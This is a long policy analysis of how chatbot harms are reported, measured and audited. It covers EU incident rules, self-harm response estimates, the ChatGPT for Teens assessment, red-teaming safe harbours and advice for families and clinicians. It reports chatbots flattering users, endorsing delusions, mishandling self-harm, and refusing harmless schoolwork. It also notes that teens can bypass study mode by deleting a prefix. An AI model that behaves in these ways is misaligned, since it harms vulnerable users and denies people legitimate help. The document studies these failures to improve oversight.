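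The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has nothing to apply to until the rules that classify those systems take effect, even though the regulation doesn't list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones. Latvia's central bank reads the change this way, and its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the two new dates for incident reporting. Most systems already on the market when those rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

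A therapy chatbot sold as a medical device can be high-risk, but *Article 73*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires its maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients come under the separate rules for medical devices.

Article 55 is more likely to cover the man's case if he was using an assistant such as ChatGPT. Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to look for serious incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In Nora's case, this could help only if someone told the model's developer about her injury.

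Deadlines that start when a company "becomes aware" of an incident give it another reason not to look. Article 73 partly offsets this by requiring a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, even if it isn't proven. A company can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate, and warn the authorities before altering the system in any way that could obscure the cause. For a chatbot, that would mean keeping a copy of the faulty version, including its hidden instructions, even if the company replaced it for users immediately.

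The public may learn little from these reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones.

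### Learning from drug side effects

Many incidents are discovered only because someone reports them. This was true of more than a third of the incidents in a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The share may well be higher for chatbot side effects, because software can probably detect a fault in a cloud service more easily than a user's delusion.

Drug regulators have relied on such reports for decades. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand patients at most, so rare side effects often appear only later. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors, pharmacists, patients and relatives can all send a report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They only need to suspect that a drug caused the problem.

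In the United States, patients and clinicians can voluntarily report drug side effects to the Food and Drug Administration through its MedWatch programme. Manufacturers must report side effects that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning about them.

Regulators then look for drugs that have an unusually large share of reports about one problem. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

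PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

The ratio divides the share of reports about one drug that mention the problem (a of n) by the share for all other drugs (c of m). In an invented chatbot example, 30 of 200 reports about one companion app mention delusions, compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about all other chatbots. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio is 3, and the regulator should investigate the app.

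The ratio is useful because the regulator can calculate it without knowing how many people use each product. But it doesn't show how common the problem is, and publicity can distort it. If a newspaper reports that the app made someone delusional, other users may recognise the problem and report it. A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the reports closely and commission a study.

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that regulators such as the MHRA could log mental health harms from AI in a similar way. They present this as a possible benefit of recognising AI-associated psychosis as a distinct condition, because agreed criteria would help clinicians identify cases consistently. But regulators needn't wait for psychiatrists to decide whether it is a distinct condition. People could use a Yellow Card for chatbots to report what happened, which chatbot the affected person used and why they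 suspect a connection.

The comparison with drugs fails partly because a chatbot, unlike a tablet, has no known dose. Two people who each talk to one for an hour may get completely different replies, and in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who used chatbots for longer each day didn't benefit more from stopping. A report should therefore describe what the conversations were about and how they changed, as well as how long they lasted.

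A drug stays much the same from one month to the next, and a batch number can identify a bad batch. But a user who reports a harmful chat usually can't tell which version of the chatbot produced it. Companies could solve this by labeling each conversation with a code that identifies the model, hidden instructions and filters in use.

Chatbots have no prescriber, which is harder to fix. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows some of the patient's history, can warn about side effects and may see the patient again. Prescription records also give regulators a rough idea of how many people take each drug. With a chatbot, often only the company knows how many people use it, and no professional is responsible for checking how they are doing.

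Harm from chatbots is in one way easier to investigate than harm from drugs, because chatbots usually leave a transcript. A user could attach the relevant conversation to a report, and an investigator could see whether the chatbot had encouraged a delusion or tried to talk the user out of it. Attaching the conversation would need to be optional, since it might contain private information about the user and other people.

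A voluntary reporting scheme for the public would still miss many harms, since even researchers running formal trials often fail to report them. Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone (2024), in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, describe a review of 23 trials of digital mental health tools. Only 26% of the trials gave the number of adverse events in their main findings, and 17% examined whether the tool was responsible. Hall and colleagues also warn that people seldom report problems with online tools unprompted, even when they have a way to do it.

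### Why raw counts mislead

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share reported

Exposure is the number of people or conversations that the harm could have affected. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in one year and harms someone in one of every 100,000. If people report 1% of those 1,000 harms, there are 10 reports. The next year it has 300 million conversations and harms someone in one of every 200,000. After a famous lawsuit, people report 4% of those 1,500 harms, which makes 60 reports. Reports have risen sixfold and total harm by 50%, but the risk per conversation has halved.

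Counts from public databases are particularly sensitive to the share of incidents reported, because the databases depend heavily on the news. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, so its coverage depends a good deal on what a small group happens to read.

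The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It groups articles within a four-day window, so it may record an old incident again when a lawsuit or magazine feature brings it back into the news. Its total may therefore overstate the number of separate events.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident must pass before it enters such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the people running the database have to find the report and judge that it fits their definition. If half the incidents at each stage got through, only one in 64 would reach the database. A shocking reply that spreads on social media is much more likely to get there than a slow loss of friendships.

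### Asking a question that has an answer

To find out whether a harm is growing, an analyst has to estimate exposure and harm separately. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question that has four parts, which they call SORT:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm.
- Risk event: the harm to count.
- Timeframe: the period to count it in.

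"Is AI making people suicidal?" has a vague subject and no opportunity, risk event or timeframe. The paper's example covers conversations between US users and chatbots (subject) in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (opportunity). The measure is how many of these conversations each calendar year (timeframe) include the chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them (risk event).

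The analyst then looks for a complete, authoritative count. If there isn't one, the next best evidence is an estimate pieced together from partial sources, followed by experts' judgement. If the experts can't agree, or the top of their plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst should decline to answer.

Finally, the analyst compares two periods and classifies the trend:

- Escalating: the harm rate is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
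- Mitigating: exposure is rising, but the harm rate is steady or falling.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling, but the harm rate is steady or rising.
- Receding: the harm rate is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

The word "mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should, because total harm can still grow if exposure rises faster than the rate of harm falls, as the self-harm example shows.

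### Bad responses about self-harm, 2024 to 2025

Nobody publishes a full count of the conversations in question, so the researchers built an estimate from partial sources:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the missing months.
2. They took the 18% of users who are in the United States and scaled the result up to all chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI services. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
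3. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's October 2025 figure for users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent.
4. They estimated the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

As a check on the third step, four million conversations in 2024 implies an average of about 51 million weekly users, since 51 million × 0.0015 × 52 weeks is about 4 million.

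| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The rate of bad responses nearly halved, while their total number rose by about two-thirds. The paper inverts the last ratio, printing it as "3/1.7 = 0.55". But 3/1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean that the rate had risen. The correct ratio is 1.7/3, which supports the paper's conclusion that the rate fell.

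They classify the trend as mitigating but give this a probability of only 58.6%. To calculate this probability, they assumed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The true number of bad responses in 2025, for example, would probably lie between 2 million and 8 million. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and classified each result. The trend was escalating in 9.8% of the draws and unclassifiable in 31.6%.

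Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method, which produces yearly totals, can't detect a rise and fall within a single year, and their own inputs imply that one occurred in 2025. If the number of users grew steadily that year, chatbots gave roughly 650,000 bad responses in July, when the assumed failure rate was still 60%, and about 130,000 in December, when it was 8%. The December figure is about the same as the one for January 2024, although there were seven times as many users. On these figures, harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but had fallen sharply by the end of the year.

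### How far to trust the estimate

One weakness of the estimate is that it applies OpenAI's figures to every company. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so any difference between ChatGPT and other chatbots matters more in the second year. Suppose OpenAI had two-thirds of users in 2025, and every other chatbot still responded badly 60% of the time. The overall rate would still have fallen, but to about 42%, which means 5 million bad responses instead of the published estimate of 4 million.

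An average can also hide a problem in a small part of the market. Companion apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, but they are popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the prominent suicide cases. These apps could have become more dangerous without changing the total much. The researchers suggest analysing teenagers and companion apps separately, which would be more useful to a regulator than refining the overall figure.

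The failure rates are a bigger problem because they come from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, yet the researchers apply them to all conversations about suicide and self-harm. Ordinary conversations probably go wrong much less often. If the true rates were a tenth as high in both years, there would have been 240,000 bad responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The percentage increase would be the same, because an error that inflates both years' rates by the same factor cancels out in the comparison.

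But the error may have changed. OpenAI was working to improve its models on this kind of difficult case, so ordinary replies may have improved less than its test results. If the failure rate in ordinary conversations fell only from 6% to 5%, bad responses would have risen from 240,000 to 600,000. The trend would still count as mitigating, but such a small fall could easily be a measurement error.

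Some of the 2024 figures are guesses based on later data. The 60% failure rate comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but the estimate also applies it to the months before that. The 0.15% comes from a single analysis in October 2025, and the share of users who talked about suicide may have been different a year earlier.

The estimate also doesn't show how many people came to harm, because some users will have ignored a bad response and others will have got help elsewhere. It is reasonable, though not strong, evidence that ChatGPT's replies about self-harm improved, but poor evidence that chatbots gave 4 million bad responses in 2025.

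### Millions of replies and a handful of cases

The researchers also searched the two public databases for incidents that matched their question. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matches in 2024, both suicides, and 12 in 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individuals who had died, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests, and three were reports about wider patterns.

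In the OECD's monitor, the number of matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general reports, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. Someone relying on the raw count would have concluded that the problem had grown almost tenfold.

The databases mostly record people whose injury or death became news, while the estimate of 4 million counts chatbot replies, most of which only the user saw. The recorded cases are too few to show a trend, but they include details that the estimate lacks, such as what the chatbot told the person over several months.

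Counting the people affected in each entry doesn't reliably show whether harm is growing. The AI Incident Database's total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 people, compared with two in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries. One was about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a company that published nothing would have looked safer.

Mandatory reporting makes it easier to measure harm from self-driving cars. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes, so Mengesha and colleagues could take their harm figures from one official source, which recorded 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They still had to estimate the distance driven. Using that estimate, they found that the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and they put the probability of a mitigating trend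 at 91%.

A similar rule for chatbots couldn't rely on incident reports alone, because a bad reply in a private conversation leaves no visible damage. Regulators could instead require large companies to grade a random sample of conversations about self-harm every three months. Each company would publish their number, the share with a bad response and the chatbot versions involved. It would have to include ordinary conversations as well as difficult ones, and keep its grading method the same or explain any change. The public would still have to trust each company to grade its own chatbot honestly.

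## Letting independent researchers and auditors check

A company that evaluates its own chatbot has reasons to be lenient, since a bad result can delay a release, alarm users or become evidence in a lawsuit. Even an honest company can overlook a harm, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. A third-party audit, done by people independent of the chatbot's developer and deployer, helps with both problems. But the company holds most of what an auditor needs, including conversations, error rates and internal test results.

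A company can fairly refuse to share some of this. It shouldn't give outsiders conversations that identify users. Publishing the exact rules of a self-harm filter would help people get round it, and competitors would want a model's weights. The European Commission's rules on researchers' access to data from large online services also protect trade secrets and security.

None of these reasons justifies hiding how often a filter fails, how many users the company referred to a helpline, or which model version it tested. When auditors need private material, the company can run their analysis on its own computers and release only the totals.

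### Testing the public product

Anyone with an account can send a chatbot test messages and grade the replies. This is the cheapest kind of outside check, and it doesn't need the company's cooperation. It shows how the product responds to invented users, but not what happens to real ones. The results also depend on which messages the testers write.

A prominent recent example is Common Sense Media's testing of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT turns them on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, its testers confirmed that their accounts were in the new mode and sent the same prompts again. They used more than 4,000 prompts, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens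 Risk Assessment* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media.

Its "unacceptable risk" rating applied to everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm, but it failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. The institute set a pass mark of 95% for five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three.

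Some results were worse than before the launch. Writing from inside the institute, Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that when clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

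The testers also linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent got an alert. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. In another test, people using accounts registered to adults spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts that suggested they were teenagers, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

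### OpenAI's reply and what outsiders couldn't see

OpenAI said the testing didn't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that linking a parent's account can take several hours and that, according to OpenAI, much of the alert testing happened before then. Fowler replies that alerts also failed well after linking had finished.

OpenAI could help settle this because it has records of when each account finished linking and whether its detector flagged the conversations. The accounts belong to the testers, so with their permission OpenAI could release the records without exposing any real teenager. The records might also show whether alerts depend on an account's history, as the institute suspects. If they do, alerts would be least reliable for a teenager who mentions a crisis for the first time.

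The age test Fowler describes lasted one week, but OpenAI says its system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate someone's age. The test therefore shows that a 13-year-old can spend at least a week in the adult version, but not that the system never works. OpenAI says users get some extra protection during the wait, though less than in the teenage version.

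OpenAI also said its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the period. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's results. Suppose 1,000 teenage conversations needed a hotline in July and ChatGPT gave one in 33% of them, or 330. If 2,000 needed one in September, after schools had reopened, and ChatGPT gave it in 23%, the total would be 460. Displays would have risen by 39% even though ChatGPT had become less reliable. To show that ChatGPT had improved, OpenAI would have to publish how many conversations needed a hotline and how many of those got one.

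The institute's before-and-after comparison has limits too. If the replies were independent, each round would need at least about 155 of them for a fall from 33% to 23% to be unlikely to be chance. Even a real fall might not be due to the new mode, because OpenAI could have changed something else in ChatGPT during the same weeks. But the result matters whatever caused it, because the cause makes no difference to a teenager in a crisis.

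ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) points out that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has complete editorial independence, and it urged a funder to keep teenagers off its main product, which is some evidence of that. Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group, which might make it stricter than a neutral tester. Readers can check for bias in either direction if they can see the prompts and the grading rules.

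### Terms that discourage testing

Six of nine large AI providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may deter outside evaluators, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Cohere's terms are the most explicit, banning use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which the companies could stretch to cover some benchmarking.

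A psychologist who tests how a chatbot responds to delusions isn't building a competing product, so most of these clauses probably wouldn't apply. The finding describes the terms and doesn't show how many researchers gave up a study because of them. But companies do enforce such clauses. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university researcher without a legal department may prefer to avoid the risk.

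Testing for side effects can also require breaking a company's rules. A tester may have to pretend to be 13 or suicidal, and the company may suspend the account. A tester who simulates a violent threat could even be reported to the police.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies protect good-faith safety research in two ways. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from being suspended for this research. A company could provide it by letting universities or other independent bodies decide which researchers qualify, or by offering a fair appeal to anyone it suspends.

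No large chatbot developer appears to have adopted the whole proposal. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some protection for security research in 2024, but Meta and Anthropic kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Policies written for security flaws may also not protect someone who finds that a chatbot encourages dependence.

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour instead, so that researchers don't have to rely on each company's goodwill. It would cover good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. But a ban on commercial purposes could exclude professional auditors, who charge for their work. And if researchers had to give notice before testing, the company could treat their accounts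 differently, so notice should come after the tests and before publication.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes:

- Researchers would use a standard form to describe a flaw, including which system has it and how to reproduce it.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not just security problems, and protect the people who report them.
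- A coordinating body would pass reports to every company the flaw might affect.

The third change matters most for companion apps. If a tester finds that one app's character discourages users from seeing friends, the cause may lie in a model that 50 other apps also use. The tester may not know which model it is, but the coordinating body could ask. Unlike an incident report, a flaw report can be filed before anyone is hurt. Several AI companies already pay outsiders for reports of security flaws or ways around their safeguards, but these schemes mostly cover deliberate attacks and misuse.

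### Chats from users

Real conversations can include things testers wouldn't think to write. Researchers can ask users to donate their chats, and ChatGPT lets people download their history to do so. The user decides what to share, so the company can't veto the study. Donated chats can cover months of use, and researchers can interview donors about what was happening at the time. Vecchione and colleagues combined interviews with a four-week diary in which eight people recorded their chatbot use and could add transcripts.

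But volunteers aren't typical users. Someone who is ashamed of a conversation may leave it out, and a person who still believes a delusion is unlikely to offer their chats to a study of delusions. People who have died can't volunteer, although their families can sometimes share their chats. A chat may also contain the secrets of a friend or partner who never agreed to take part.

Public collections are much larger. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers at Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere offered free access to OpenAI's models through their website to users who agreed to let them collect and publish the chats. Anyone can download the collection of more than a million conversations, so other researchers can check an analysis or try a different one.

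The publishers of a chat collection decide what to include and what to remove for privacy. *WildChat*'s users had to find a website popular with software developers, so they probably differ from ChatGPT's users. They also didn't need an account, which may have encouraged them to try things they wouldn't under their own names. The chats come from older models on a different interface, so they are better for studying what people ask than for judging how ChatGPT behaves now.

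### Working with the company

Companies can give researchers money, free use of a model or help with data. Free use only lets researchers do more testing from outside, while a partnership can allow studies that no outsider could do alone. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

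In such a project, however, the company chooses its partners and the data they see, and it can decline to renew the arrangement. Researchers who hope for another project may avoid awkward questions without anyone telling them to. A partnership is more credible if the researchers publish their plan in advance and the contract guarantees their right to publish the results.

Under an audit contract, a company pays outsiders to examine its system, and they may get to see internal documents and interview staff. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which examines what a system does and usually takes place after release, from "assurance", which also examines how people build and run it. Their assurance process has four parts:

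1. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life.
2. Assessors interview the people involved, from managers and developers to users and others whom the system affects.
3. They compare the system, and the work behind it, with a list of good practices.
4. They write a report with recommendations.

Interviews could have mattered more than test messages in the case of Nora, the invented 15-year-old whose app flagged two messages about self-harm. Test messages would have shown that the filter worked, but an interviewer who asked who read the flagged messages would have learned that nobody did.

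Kim's team tried the process on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. Their results suggest that the process is practical and can find problems specific to each system, but don't show that it works for a chatbot with millions of users.

A chatbot's developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to report favorably. The developer can also define the task narrowly, for instance by asking whether the chatbot gives out a helpline number but not whether it encourages dependence. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, which is why many countries limit who may audit a company and for how long.

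### Access that the law compels

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, even if the company objects to their questions. The Act now covers part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

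Article 40 of the Act creates two kinds of access. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. They must belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties, according to *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), a notice from UKE, Poland's communications regulator. The regulator that vets the researchers also decides how they get the data, taking account of personal information, trade secrets and security, according to VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025). The company can ask for changes to a request that threatens its secrets or security, but must suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs.

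Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to data already public on a service's interface. This access is much more useful on a social network, where millions of posts are public, than on ChatGPT, where other people's conversations are private.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat function hasn't been designated separately, but argue that it could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators reject this reading, researchers might get data on how ChatGPT cites news sites but not on how it answers a suicidal teenager when it doesn't search the web.

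The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. A chatbot can also come under the Act when it is part of a larger service. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform. Most companion apps are too small to qualify, so their users may be the last to benefit.

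Legal access covers only risks in the EU, and researchers can request only what the company has recorded. If OpenAI doesn't track whether people who got a helpline number used it, no regulator can make it produce those records. The Act also requires designated services to pay for an independent audit every year, and it limits the other work auditors can do for the company. These auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, not whether its users are well.

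### Judging an audit

Six questions help to show how much an audit is worth. The last column applies them to the assessment of ChatGPT for Teens.

| Question | What to look for | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: who paid, and who could stop publication? | The auditor names its funders and has the final say on the report | OpenAI is a funder; the institute says it has full editorial control |
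| Access: what could the auditor see? | Internal records and staff, or at least an admission of what was out of reach | The public product, with no view of OpenAI's logs |
| Version: what exactly did the auditor test? | Dates, settings, type of account and a dated model version | Dates and account types; OpenAI doesn't disclose which dated version runs on its chat page |
| Length: how long were the conversations? | Long conversations, and accounts with weeks of history | Up to an hour on new accounts, plus some accounts with weeks of history |
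| Publication: can others check the work? | Prompts, grading rules and all results, including good ones | A public report with a stated pass mark and both good and bad results |
| Follow-up: what happens next? | A deadline for the company to reply, and a second test after it makes changes | OpenAI disputes the findings; a new test on fully linked accounts would answer its main objection |

Follow-up after an audit is easy to neglect. Kim and colleagues note that audits of AI systems rarely hold organisations accountable. A contract or law can help by setting the date of a follow-up test before the first test begins and requiring the company to publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

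## What users, families and clinicians can do

Users, parents and clinicians can take their own precautions while companies and auditors argue over test results. Most of the usual advice is plausible, but researchers have tested very little of it.

### Precautions for users

Anyone who plans to act on a chatbot's answer about health, money or law should check it with a source outside the chatbot. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a poor check. Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots abandon their first answer too readily when users challenge it, so a retraction may be no more reliable than the answer.

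For personal matters, it can help to tell the story from the other side. Suppose a man thinks his neighbours signal to each other with their porch lights. He could open a new chat and write as one of the neighbours, explaining that the man next door keeps accusing them of signalling. If the chatbot sides with the neighbour too, it probably agrees with whoever is typing, and its earlier agreement was not evidence that the man was right.

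Starting a new conversation also clears the chatbot's own earlier messages. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, such messages made the chatbot more likely to keep endorsing a delusion. But a chatbot with memory can carry old material into a new chat. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. New chats can also do harm, because a user who dislikes a sceptical reply can keep opening them until the chatbot agrees.

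Users might become less attached to a chatbot if they set it to a cooler tone. A cooler tone reduced attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but they changed the model internally, and a tone setting may have a weaker effect. Many people also won't choose a cooler tone because they prefer a flattering chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The evidence for taking a break is somewhat better. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness, but this doesn't show that cutting daily use from two hours to one would help.

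No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these habits prevents dependence or delusions. They take little effort, so they still seem worth trying.

Users and their relatives can also watch for signs of trouble. These come from the cases that Au Yeung and colleagues reviewed and the questions that Dohnány's team suggest for clinicians:

- The person loses sleep or neglects work to keep talking to the chatbot.
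- They see less of friends and family, or feel that only the chatbot understands them.
- They have become more certain of something that the chatbot confirms and other people doubt.
- They let it make important decisions or follow its instructions.
- They become distressed when they can't use it.

Nobody has measured how well these signs predict harm. Believing the chatbot is conscious is also common in the reported cases, but it is a weak sign by itself. Au Yeung's team cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed AI systems were already conscious. Most reported cases began with ordinary use and developed gradually, so a change over several weeks matters more than one strange conversation. Someone who notices such a change should tell a person they trust or a doctor, and call emergency services if anyone is in immediate danger.

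### What parents can do

*What Parents Can See* (2026) found that, in posts on Reddit's parenting forums, 39% of parents' accounts mentioned restricting a child's use of AI companions, 37% supervising it and 32% giving advice. Only 3% mentioned using a chatbot with the child. Parents who supervised did so mostly by reading the chat logs.

ChatGPT's parental controls don't give parents those logs. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then block ChatGPT during "quiet hours", turn off memory or voice, and stop OpenAI from using the teenager's conversations to improve its models. Besides alerts about self-harm, the parent may get alerts about possible disordered eating and, in some cases, violence. These alerts describe only the type of concern.

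ChatGPT's parental controls are easy to avoid. A teenager can unlink their account from a parent's at any time, although the parent gets a notice. Consumer Reports points out that a teenager can also open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in, and the parent would get no notice of either. During study hours set by a parent, new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that students could leave it by deleting the "@study" prefix.

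The alerts have performed poorly in tests. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had adults use a child's account to hold seven kinds of risky conversation. Conversations about physical harm triggered alerts most often, but not every time. Sexual content and health questions triggered some alerts, while fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations triggered none. ChatGPT also refused some harmless schoolwork, such as questions about anatomy.

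OpenAI doesn't currently promise alerts about fraud or malware, so their absence is a limit of the design. The missing alerts about suicide and self-harm in the institute's later tests are more worrying, although OpenAI disputes those results. Alerts can take a few hours to start after accounts are linked, so parents who want them should link the accounts before there is a problem.

These tests counted alerts and refusals, but no study appears to have measured whether linked accounts or quiet hours make teenagers safer. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which parental controls backfired by undermining children's autonomy. A girl who knows that her father may get an alert might stop telling the chatbot about self-harm. She might tell him instead, which would be an improvement, or she might tell nobody, which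 would not.

ChatGPT's controls would not have helped Nora, the invented 15-year-old, because she used another company's app and gave a false birth year. Her father could have asked which apps she used at night and whether she would show him the character she talked to. Asking calmly probably matters. One parent in the Reddit posts described trying to keep "a guilt-free environment" so the child would go on talking.

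### What clinicians can ask and record

Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to ask about chatbot use whenever they assess new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, as they do about drugs and alcohol. They call this a "technological history". Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom have seen such patients in British clinics, suggest seven groups of questions. The table combines the two proposals and adds some details to record.

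| Subject | What to ask | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Which chatbots do you use, by text or voice, how often, and at night? | Products, dates when use began or increased, lost sleep |
| Settings | Have you given it instructions about how to treat you? Does it remember you? | Custom instructions and memory settings |
| Relationship | Is it a tool, a companion or something else? Do you talk to friends and family less? | Attachment, and any change in contact with people |
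| Symptoms and beliefs | Do you discuss your symptoms with it? Has it confirmed things that other people question? | The belief, how certain the patient is, and the chat itself if the patient consents |
| Decisions | Has it told you to do anything? | What the patient did, including any change to medication |
| Stopping | How do you feel when you can't use it? | Distress, and whether symptoms change during a break |

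Dates are especially useful to record. Abesadze and colleagues describe one patient who relapsed when she had stopped her medication and was still using a chatbot. A record of when her sleep, medication and chatbot use each changed would have given her doctors more evidence about the cause, though it might not have settled the question.

Nobody has shown that asking patients about chatbot use helps clinicians find cases they would otherwise miss or improves treatment. But it takes only a few minutes, and a patient may not think to mention a chatbot unless someone asks. Clinicians should also ask what the patient gets from the chatbot, because someone who relies on it for comfort may need another source of comfort before cutting down.

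Treatment is equally untested. Dohnány's team suggest teaching patients to see the chatbot as playing a role. Au Yeung's team suggest adapting cognitive behavioural therapy so that patients practise checking a chatbot's claims against reality.

### Where a complaint can disappear

Suppose that the invented woman who got no helpline number at three in the morning decides the next day to report the reply. Her complaint has to get through seven steps:

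1. She has to find the button. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. Some others offered it on the web but not on a phone.
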